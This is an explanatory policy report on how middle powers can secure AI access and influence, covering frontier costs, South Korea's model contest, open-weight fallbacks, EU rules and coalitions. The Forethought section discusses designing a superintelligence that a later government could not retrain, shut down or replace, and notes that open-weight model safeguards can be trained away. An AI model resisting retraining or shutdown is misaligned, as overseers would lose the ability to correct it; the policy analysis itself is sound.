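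Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese side also reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

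Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or date. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* think this will make it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises.

The United States was meanwhile trying to slow China's AI without slowing its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from using American processors in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met, and China threatened countermeasures. China now has reason to suspect that any American proposal to pace AI development is meant to preserve the American lead, much as Trump suspects that China wants the United States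 to slow down so that it can catch up.

Grace's games suggest two explanations for this behaviour. Leaders who think a catastrophe is unlikely will build regardless of what the other side does. Leaders who take the danger seriously may also build if they don't trust each other to stop. Public statements cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters because an inspection agreement would help only with the lack of trust. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel there that the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

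These events also don't show how China or the United States would respond to the other's restraint, because neither government has tried it. Grace argued in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China could propose that both slow down and expect a favourable answer. Trump's remarks in September make that answer much less likely while he is president.

The leaders found it easier to talk about limiting nuclear weapons. After Xi and Trump met, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for the three countries' first summit. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

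## What a country that starts late can obtain

Since neither the United States nor China has slowed down, a country that wants its own AI has to consider what it can afford. It can try to match the best models, train a weaker one, or run one that someone else has trained. The cost ranges from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions.

### The price of staying at the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski collect the main cost estimates in a draft article that has not been peer reviewed. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the hardware and energy that leading developers use up in a model's final training run, and found that it has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. Training a 2026-generation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion. The latest figures come partly from a consultancy, and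 Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the uncertainty is wide.

The final training run is only part of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual unit for frontier training in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Researchers' pay makes up a quarter to a half of development costs. These expenses help explain why Leicht estimates that a four-year attempt to catch up would cost $500 billion, about a thousand times the cost of one training run.

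How fast the price of a frontier training run grows matters more than the price today. Suppose a country can afford a run at $500 million now, and its budget never rises.

| Yearly growth in frontier cost | What the same budget buys after three years | Budget needed to keep up | Lag behind the frontier after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/8 of a frontier run | $4 billion | About 14 months |
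| 2.4 times | 1/14 of a frontier run | $7 billion | About 16 months |
| 3.5 times | 1/43 of a frontier run | $21 billion | About 20 months |

The fractions come from compounding the growth rate over three years. The last column also allows for better software, which halves the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same $500 million would in three years pay for a model that would take about 23 times as much computation to train with today's methods. Woodward and Rogoyski calculate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost only a few million in 2026. The country's models keep improving, but the leaders have the same software and more money, so their models improve faster. On these assumptions the country falls five to seven months further behind each year.

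Cheaper chips would shorten the lag, because a fixed budget would buy more of them. The lag would be longer if the leaders kept their best methods secret. The calculation's assumptions are also generous to the country, which starts level with the frontier and has engineers as good as the leaders'. Growth in spending may slow, however, as developers run short of power, capital and data. Even then the lag would keep growing for some years, because the country would be using better software alone to match progress that the leaders had made with both better software and rising budgets. If costs grew 3.5 times a year for three years and then levelled off, the lag would keep rising from 20 months at that point to just over three and a half years before it settled.

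A country whose budget shrinks to one forty-third of what the leaders spend is also 20 months behind them, which sounds much more tolerable. How badly off it is depends on what it needs a model for and whether anyone with a newer model is working against it.

### South Korea's competition

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry began a contest among Korean companies to build large models that reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The ministry supplies processors and eliminates teams in rounds. Five teams started. Naver Cloud, which belongs to the country's main search company, did well enough on the first round's benchmarks but failed the ministry's test of independence, according to Digital Today. Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined later through a play-off.

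Four teams competed in the second round, which ended in August 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, had scored all four on its general index. The Korean figures below come from Han and Kim's *Second Round of Dokpamo* (2026), and the American ones from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

| Developer | Parameters | Index score | Ministry's decision |
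|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | Advanced |
| Leading American models | – | 61 to 63 | – |

A Korean model would have needed about 60 points to reach 95% of the top score. Motif's model got three-quarters of the leader's score, but this does not mean it had three-quarters of the ability, because the index has no natural unit. Size was a poor guide to quality, as LG's model had the most parameters and the lowest score, even though LG had come top in all three of the first round's benchmark evaluations.

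The ministry was also judging usefulness, so it eliminated Motif, the highest scorer. The Artificial Analysis index counted for 25 points out of 100, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four points. Other benchmarks counted for 15 points, expert opinion for 35 and user ratings for 25. Motif did badly with the users, a panel of 49 professionals and about 185 members of the public. Upstage got credit for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and working with a Korean chipmaker, and SK Telecom got credit for supplying a model for defence use.

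Rewarding usefulness makes sense if the aim is to get Korean AI into offices and factories, but it is a strange way to pursue 95% of frontier performance. Han and Kim ask whether the scoring matched the project's purpose. The evidence of use is also thin, since a panel of about 230 testers cannot show whether companies will choose these models when they have to pay for them.

The ministry soon decided that the contest was not enough. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April. His ministry now plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), which would start in March 2027 if parliament approves the budget in December, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The contest will continue with more emphasis on industrial uses and should produce two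 finalists in February. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that nobody is sure how the ministry will divide the work between the two programmes.

Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won on training data, with private investors matching the government's money. More than four-fifths of the public money for a Korean model would thus go to American hardware. The processor budget works out to about $290,000 per processor, six to ten times what Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster figures imply. Either the Korean sum covers much more than chips, or the two sources count processors differently.

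Nam says the target is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. That is more realistic than matching the American leaders, but anyone can already download the Chinese models for free. South Korea would be paying for a fallback in case China stops publishing them, and for a team that could then keep improving a model. Ryu makes a similar case for the original contest, saying that a year earlier South Korea was badly short of processors and few companies were trying to build models.

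He also credits the contest with taking a Korean model to third place globally on Artificial Analysis's rankings. Han and Kim put Motif tenth, perhaps from a different list. Even tenth place would be impressive, because in April the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had found that all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States and China. A late starter can evidently get quite close to the leading models on public tests, although the ministry has since dropped the company that built the Korean model.

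### Smaller ambitions

Britain has not tried to match the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its government committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. They say it achieved about a tenfold increase within a year of announcing its plan in January 2025. A Sovereign AI Unit is investing £500 million in British companies. A consortium has been building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to release it in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much.

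Britain has obtained more from its AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' models. The institute cannot keep an American model available, and British users lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. But it can tell ministers how much those users lost and whether a replacement is good enough. A government without such an institute has to learn this from the companies selling the models.

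Two Swiss universities, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model. They reported that it came close to the best fully open models, but few developers publish that much, so the comparison covers a small group that excludes frontier models.

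They trained the larger version on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. The treaty would therefore have banned a university project that produced a model of modest ability.

Egune, a company in Mongolia, works on models for the Mongolian language. The country has about 3.5 million people, so large developers have little commercial reason to serve its language well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government can adapt an open-weight model to a national language for less than $10 million. A model adapted to Mongolian has to handle the language better than foreign models do, even as they improve, but it doesn't have to match frontier models at everything else.

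The United Arab Emirates has had much more money to spend, and has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has published its own Falcon models and agreed a plan with the United States for an enormous data-centre campus. It still depends on American chips, and to get them it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on a different part of the American industry.

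### Running somebody else's model

A country can avoid the cost of training a model by downloading an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that these models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a few months on general tests. However, the gap was wider in the British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026.

Besides the test on browser flaws, Woodward and Rogoyski describe one in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

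| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that got through the whole network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the browser test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Until then, evaluators had seen only closed models complete the network. Open-weight models are therefore catching up with the earlier performance of closed models, but in July they were still a poor substitute for closed models in finding and exploiting difficult flaws.

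The comparison overstates what a paying customer would lose by switching to Kimi K3, because ordinary customers get closed models with safeguards that may make them refuse such work. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. If a government can download the model as a fallback, so can the people attacking that government.

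An AI model that trails the best ones is good enough for much defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through security logs, deciding which repairs are urgent and reviewing code. They call such a model "a floor, not parity", because it keeps defenders working but does not make them equal to the best-equipped attackers.

Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked processors. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster figures imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, so one installation would cost $2–3 million. A ministry could afford one, but a country would need many to serve all its hospitals and power companies at once.

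The supply of new open-weight models could also stop. The Chinese government could restrict its developers' future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The American government could also limit Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, 179 founders and companies signed a letter in favour of keeping access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would create single points of failure.

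Each side had money at stake. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, lose customers to free alternatives.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of open models' weights on their own machines, since a foreign hosting service can cut off access as suddenly as the provider of a closed model can. But open models already trail the frontier by a few months, so if new open releases stopped while the frontier kept moving, a country relying on its saved copies would be about a year behind within about nine months.

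### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states that cannot train frontier models to "arrange never to be helpless". Their strategy combines guarantees of access, control of inference, open-weight models as a fallback, pooled regional capacity, talent and basic cyber security.

Governments would negotiate access to models as they already do for energy and arms supplies. They would ask the producer states to publish criteria for restrictions, consult before imposing them, exempt allies and provide remedies. Such an agreement might have spared allied cyber defenders from the restrictions in June 2026. But Chatham House warns that a country that aligns with one superpower may have to adopt that power's standards and regulations, even where its public would prefer others.

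A guarantee is also only as reliable as the state that gives it. Woodward and Rogoyski's best historical example is GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, an ally for decades, still paid for its own satellite system, Galileo. They use this example to urge Washington to offer firmer assurances, but it is equally strong evidence that no assurance would be firm enough, which makes the other layers more important.

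They recommend that a government run open-weight or licensed models in domestic data centres for its own offices and critical infrastructure, which would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one in each producer state, and regularly practise switching to the local model. A withdrawal like the one in June would then make services worse without stopping them. A country that has promised Washington to limit its dealings with China could follow only part of this advice.

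The practice runs are easy to neglect and may matter most. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews research on the difference between owning technology and being able to use it. To move an essential service to another provider, staff may have to rewrite software, transfer large amounts of data, replace the systems that check users' identities, and learn new tools. A government that stored the weights but had never done this work would be unable to use them as a fallback for months.

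Pooling money lets small states afford more. European countries already share supercomputers, and the Emirates financed a machine in India that runs on American chips. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, goes further and proposes that middle powers share the cost of frontier development. Rising costs limit what that can achieve. If eight countries with equal budgets pooled them, they would offset three years of cost growth if costs doubled each year, but only about 20 months if costs grew 3.5-fold each year. After that, their combined budget would cover the same share of the costs as one country's budget did at the start.

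ECFR proposes that countries starting late look for a different technical route, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world, in the hope of a breakthrough that makes frontier AI cheaper. A country could gain a great deal from that, especially in robotics. But once the method became known, the companies with the most computing power could use it too.

The remaining layers are cheap and less glamorous. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that evaluation and training for specialists would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They think a government with little money would get more protection from patching software and guarding passwords than from training a model. Their security argument is persuasive, but it does not cover governments that want models for industry or prestige.

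### Objections to the strategy

Some people think the danger of losing access will pass. The United States restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the rules collapsed because software was so easy to copy. Open-weight models may defeat controls on AI in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls may eventually fail, but reply that they would fail slowly, and a country locked out for a year or two while models improved quickly would suffer. A better fallback would reduce the harm, so their reply also supports the cheaper layers of their strategy.

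AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks might also level off, which would give late starters time to catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that no public model could finish its simulated attack in early 2026. But the best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, and one full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome a plateau but think it unwise to plan on one. Most of what their strategy recommends would be useful even if a plateau came.

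Washington reversed the June directive within weeks, so it may have been a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, and that an executive order the same month created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the American government also appears to have pressed OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 before lifting that restriction too. Pressure on two companies within weeks would make it less likely that the directive was a one-off.

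### Four possible futures

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published their analysis in October 2026. They think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the best AI systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between those systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small gap, gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

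In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Huge amounts of computing power greatly improve AI systems, developers learn to stop rivals from copying their models, and American export controls hold China back. Washington has the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. Public access shrinks, and even allied governments have to lobby for a share. Winter-Levy thinks that some middle powers should prepare by finding a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in a part of that chain.

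Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two variables are connected, because heavy spending on computing power could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. A lag also matters more when progress is fast. A country 14 months behind might barely notice if models changed little in that time, but its model could be several generations old if they changed quickly.

Nobody knows which of these worlds is coming, so a government has to ask how each purchase would turn out if it guessed wrong.

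| What a country builds | If the frontier matters greatly | If slightly older models are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Its own frontier model | Very valuable, but perhaps affordable only for a large coalition | Mostly wasted, since cheap alternatives do the same work |
| A model that matches the best open-weight ones | Insurance if publication stops, but no match for the frontier | Hard to justify except for the skills it develops |
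| Domestic inference with stored open weights | Keeps essential services running at a lower standard | Does most of the work the country needs |
| Models for its own languages and specialised fields | Useful, with little effect on security | Useful wherever foreign models perform poorly |
| Evaluation, skills and basic cyber security | Necessary for judging threats and using any fallback | Necessary for using AI well |
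| A component that the AI industry needs | Most valuable, because it may help keep access open | Still earns money from exports |

Inference, evaluation and security are worth paying for in both columns. Together they cost less than a single frontier training run is projected to cost in late 2027. A national frontier model makes sense only in the first column, and only for countries that can keep raising their spending for years.

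South Korea's new programme is the hardest case to judge. If good open-weight models remain available, the country will have spent $3.5 billion on models it could have downloaded, but if they disappear, it will have engineers and processors that other late starters lack. A government could try to save money by waiting for signs that developers will stop publishing their models, but it could not then assemble an experienced team in a few months. Winter-Levy similarly warns that countries that wait for certainty may act too late, and cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles. Both investments succeeded, so a finance minister cannot judge from them how many similar ones failed.

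## Whether technical capacity gives a country a say in the rules

Governments that pay for national AI usually hope to gain influence as well as a secure supply. Brookings states the underlying assumption that the countries that build the leading models and control the compute will shape the terms on which everyone else takes part in the world economy.

A say in the rules can mean a promise that nobody will cut off a country's supply, a requirement that developers test their models, or a limit on how fast AI advances. A country can get one of these without the others. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to obtain what Chatham House calls privileged access to American AI. This access gave it no authority over how American companies build or test their models.

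### The European market

The European Union has no frontier developer, but it has about 450 million inhabitants and a detailed AI law. Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries a systemic risk. The model's developer must then look for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The MIRI draft would ban training above a tenth of that threshold.

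These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, have it withdrawn from the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how it will treat a large company that resists.

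The EU's AI Act already influences companies outside the EU, even in a country that attracts as much investment as Britain. British technology start-ups raised over $14.5 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026, more than those in all the other major European markets combined, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* (2026). Britain is free to write its own rules, but Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British generative-AI company, says any ambitious firm wants to sell in the EU and therefore has to follow the Act.

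Some invented figures illustrate Juijn's fear that scarce compute will weaken the Act. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in Europe and spends $500 million complying with European rules. If it has spare processors, leaving Europe would cost it most of that income. If all its processors are busy and customers elsewhere would pay $9.8 billion for the same computing time, leaving would make it $300 million better off.

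European customers could keep the company by paying 3% more, although Europe would then be paying for its own safety rules. The extra cost may also be small, since American state laws already require some of the same disclosures. Scarcity would therefore weaken the Commission's threat but might not remove it.

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht thinks a large consumer market will attract AI companies only if they make their profits from consumers and AI brings fairly modest growth at home. He thinks the European market's power over technology companies has already begun to fail. Washington can also pressure a regulator directly. ECFR says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, despite their special relationship.

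### Testing other countries' models

Britain's AI Security Institute has influence because it knows things about frontier models that most governments don't. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, in some cases before release. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

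A government that wants to make AI testing compulsory needs tests that work, so the people who design those tests can influence laws in other countries. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments committed to explore sharing knowledge of the risks of advanced models and methods for testing them. Designing tests takes expert staff and some computing power, but it costs far less than running a frontier developer.

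However, the institute cannot block a release, and others decide whether it sees the models. When the American government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the institute lost access too. It has since tested Anthropic's models, but the restriction showed that the American government could cut British ministers off from the evidence they rely on.

Britain's close relationship with the United States did not prevent this. Britain had put that relationship first in its technology policy for two decades, expecting it to bring access to technology and a say in major decisions, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). By July, a technology deal between the two countries that had promised £150 billion of investment was reportedly on hold.

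### Chip-making machines

ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gives the Netherlands more forceful influence, because the company needs Dutch permission to export them. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML ship these machines to China, and in 2023 it began to restrict exports of some older models.

Those decisions have made it harder for China to produce the chips that frontier models need. Few countries without a frontier developer have affected the race as much. But the Netherlands acted to support an American policy after years of American pressure, and what it gained in return is much less clear. RUSI, a London defence think tank, warned in October 2026 that China could retaliate if the Dutch agreed to further American controls.

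The Dutch would find it harder to use ASML against the United States. American export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and ASML's most advanced machines contain parts from its own factories in the United States. Withholding machines would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have.

A country can also lose such an asset by selling it. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people in Britain then saw the purchase as a compliment to the country's AI industry. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments have the power to block similar sales.

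### Leicht's bottlenecks

Leicht wants other countries to develop positions like the Dutch one. He argues that as AI makes intelligence cheaper, the other things an economy needs will become the bottleneck. An AI system may design a vaccine, for example, but somebody still has to manufacture it.

He advises each government to choose a non-AI sector that limits what AI can achieve in the real world and matters in the competition between the United States and China. His examples include robotics in South Korea and Japan, special sources of data in Israel and Singapore, and manufacturing in Germany and Japan. The government would modernise the sector, buy AI for it at market prices and keep only enough compute at home for crucial inference. It would then offer the sector's output to a superpower in exchange for models, chips and protection.

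Leicht thinks a superpower would accept because AI multiplies the industrial and military capacity a country already has. If China had 200 units of industrial capacity and the United States had 100, and Chinese AI doubled what each unit produced, American AI would have to quadruple output per unit to match China. If allies contributed another 100 units, doubling would be enough. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Washington might prefer strong allies with good models to weak allies without them.

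The argument is strongest when the race is close. If the United States were far ahead, or could use AI to build its own factories quickly, it would need its allies less. Leicht replies that this isn't inevitable, given how long comparative advantage has lasted and how far ahead some allies start. But comparative advantage only explains why the United States would keep buying German machines, not whether it would suffer badly without them, which German leverage requires.

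The plan is attractive in practice because it helps industries that already have workers and political support, and because a country that followed it would still have better factories if AI fell short of expectations. Leicht advises governments to bargain early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI grows more important.

Countries with technical capacity would bargain for access. A country that has made itself valuable by helping the United States win the AI race is badly placed to ask it to slow down.

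### Brookings's purchasing plan

Brookings suggests that the governments of middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, make binding commitments to buy industrial AI and robotics from one another's companies. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other places where it matters who controls a system and which country's law applies. There, a Japanese supplier might win a contract over a cheaper Chinese one.

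The commitments to buy would have to be binding so that companies could borrow against them. Reciprocity would give each government something to show its own taxpayers. Data from real use would also help the companies improve their products.

Large buyers can write rules into their contracts too. Chatham House recommends that partner countries adopt common purchasing standards and insist that suppliers' systems work with competing ones. Science|Business reports that the European Commission has proposed something similar within the EU, with four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services. More sensitive public uses would require a higher level. The proposal would still allow American cloud companies to keep expanding.

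Brookings admits that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. European governments also tend to compete over where to put computing centres and whose companies should benefit. In February 2025 the EU announced a goal of €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". When the Commission invited bids in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money.

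Trade law could be another obstacle. The United States and many potential members belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that forbids them to discriminate against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers. The potential members could invoke the agreement's security exception, but the United States might dispute that hospital software qualifies. Brookings expects the United States to react either way, perhaps through licence conditions on processors or threats to security relationships.

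Joint procurement is still mainly a proposal. It might give members better suppliers and more control over the systems they buy. It would affect frontier developers only if they wanted the contracts enough to accept the conditions.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought's plan is for a future in which superintelligence leaves the United States producing perhaps 99% of the world's output. The plan does not advise middle powers to develop their own frontier models.

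In the first stage, other countries would keep as much economic and military weight as possible while AI is improving. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To get these, they could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also build factories, robots and batteries, which AI needs to create wealth. If enough of this industry remained outside the United States, they could stay important indefinitely.

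Forethought also recommends that countries adopt a lot of frontier AI, so that companies would lose more money by cutting them off. But a country that did this would also suffer more from losing access. Adoption gives a country leverage only if the company's loss matters more to whoever decides on the cutoff than the country's loss matters to the country. In June 2026 that decision belonged to the American government, which did not depend on Anthropic's revenue.

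The plan therefore needs a stronger threat. If Washington refused to share its best AI, middle powers would offer China their chips and semiconductor equipment instead. Taiwan could not make this threat very credibly, because China claims it as its territory. Japan and South Korea would endanger alliances they rely on for defence. Forethought recognises that the idea is far outside current politics, but thinks that could change as governments grasp what is at stake.

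Later, allies might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. A kill switch could work as part of a deal, because allies could still use it after the United States no longer needed foreign chips. But it is hard to see why the United States would agree to one for a country too weak to insist on it.

In the first stage, middle powers would ask for a pause or slowdown. In the second, a safeguard in case the first fails, they would also demand that the developers of superintelligence design it to refuse orders to attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use the system to conquer them.

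The United States would give up little by doing this if it had no wish to dominate other countries. But a promise is binding only if a later government cannot undo it, whether by retraining the system, turning it off, replacing it with an obedient one, or bombing the computers that run it. To prevent that, Americans would have to permanently hand ultimate military and political power to an AI, which Forethought concedes might seem insane to them.

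Inspectors also could not verify the arrangement from the system's training alone. They would have to predict whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. A more realistic version might begin with a request that the US government publish the rules its military models follow and make those models obey international law. Forethought advises allies to press for this now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

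The author, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, also considers whether the world should want strong middle powers. They could preserve democracy if the American system failed, and they might press the superpowers to slow down. But more independent powers could also make war more likely and intensify the race.

### What coalitions have obtained

Several coalitions of middle powers reached agreements in the autumn of 2026, with mixed results so far. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that such countries can gain more influence through partnerships built on complementary strengths than by pursuing independence they cannot achieve.

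**Pax Silica** is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to models. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended its launch in December 2025 but did not sign its declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined after France dropped its opposition.

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they should protect, and resolved to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which includes the text, lists five proposed groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience.

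The partners got some of the language they wanted, including references to reducing excessive dependence and to mutually beneficial access to technology. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" simply means artificial intelligence for some of them. But the declaration does not oblige the United States to keep supplying models, to consult its partners before restricting them, or to make American developers test for danger. Its definitions deal mainly with keeping technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands, which was already American policy.

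Israel's government sees the arrangement more favourably. Erez Askal, head of its national AI directorate, says real technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. He expects Israel to have a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure. The working groups may give members some influence over how Pax Silica develops, but so far members have mostly accepted an American agenda that overlaps with their own.

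Joining Pax Silica may also restrict what countries do elsewhere. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters reported the draft in August but could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter's immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan had joined both groups because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI. Brookings fears that the wording could also cover a middle-power project unconnected with China.

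Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the others, according to A News. By signing, the Netherlands, which has the strongest bottleneck, would commit to protecting such technology without being guaranteed access to American models in return.

Canada and the EU agreed at their Montreal summit at the end of October to cooperate on cloud services, computing and AI models, as News' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026) reports. Canada will join the EU's shared supercomputing programme, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. Prime Minister Mark Carney also announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to AM800 CKLW's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’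 status at Canada-EU summit*.

Canada and the EU negotiated these terms with each other, so both had a say, whereas Pax Silica's members largely did not. Even so, some ambitions were scaled back. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had suggested making Canada an associate member of the EU, but Germany reportedly led an effort to keep the phrase "associate member" out of the joint statement.

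Some campaigners wanted the summit to address frontier AI as well. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, called for an alliance that would share computing power among its members, make it easy for users to change suppliers, and license and inspect the most powerful systems. The summit made progress on shared computing, but the announced agreements did not include licensing or inspection. Tapscott accepts that middle powers cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop.

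The leaders of **Norway and Finland** appealed directly to the laboratories in September, when they published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). More than 20 leaders endorsed it, but the United States and China did not sign. The signatories want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider a United Nations institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and sets no technical thresholds.

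Britain did not sign either, although it has the best-known evaluation institute. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should lead these efforts, which would strengthen its position and give it a leading role in AI security. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to work for a global agreement, and the country takes over the presidency of the Group of 20 this month.

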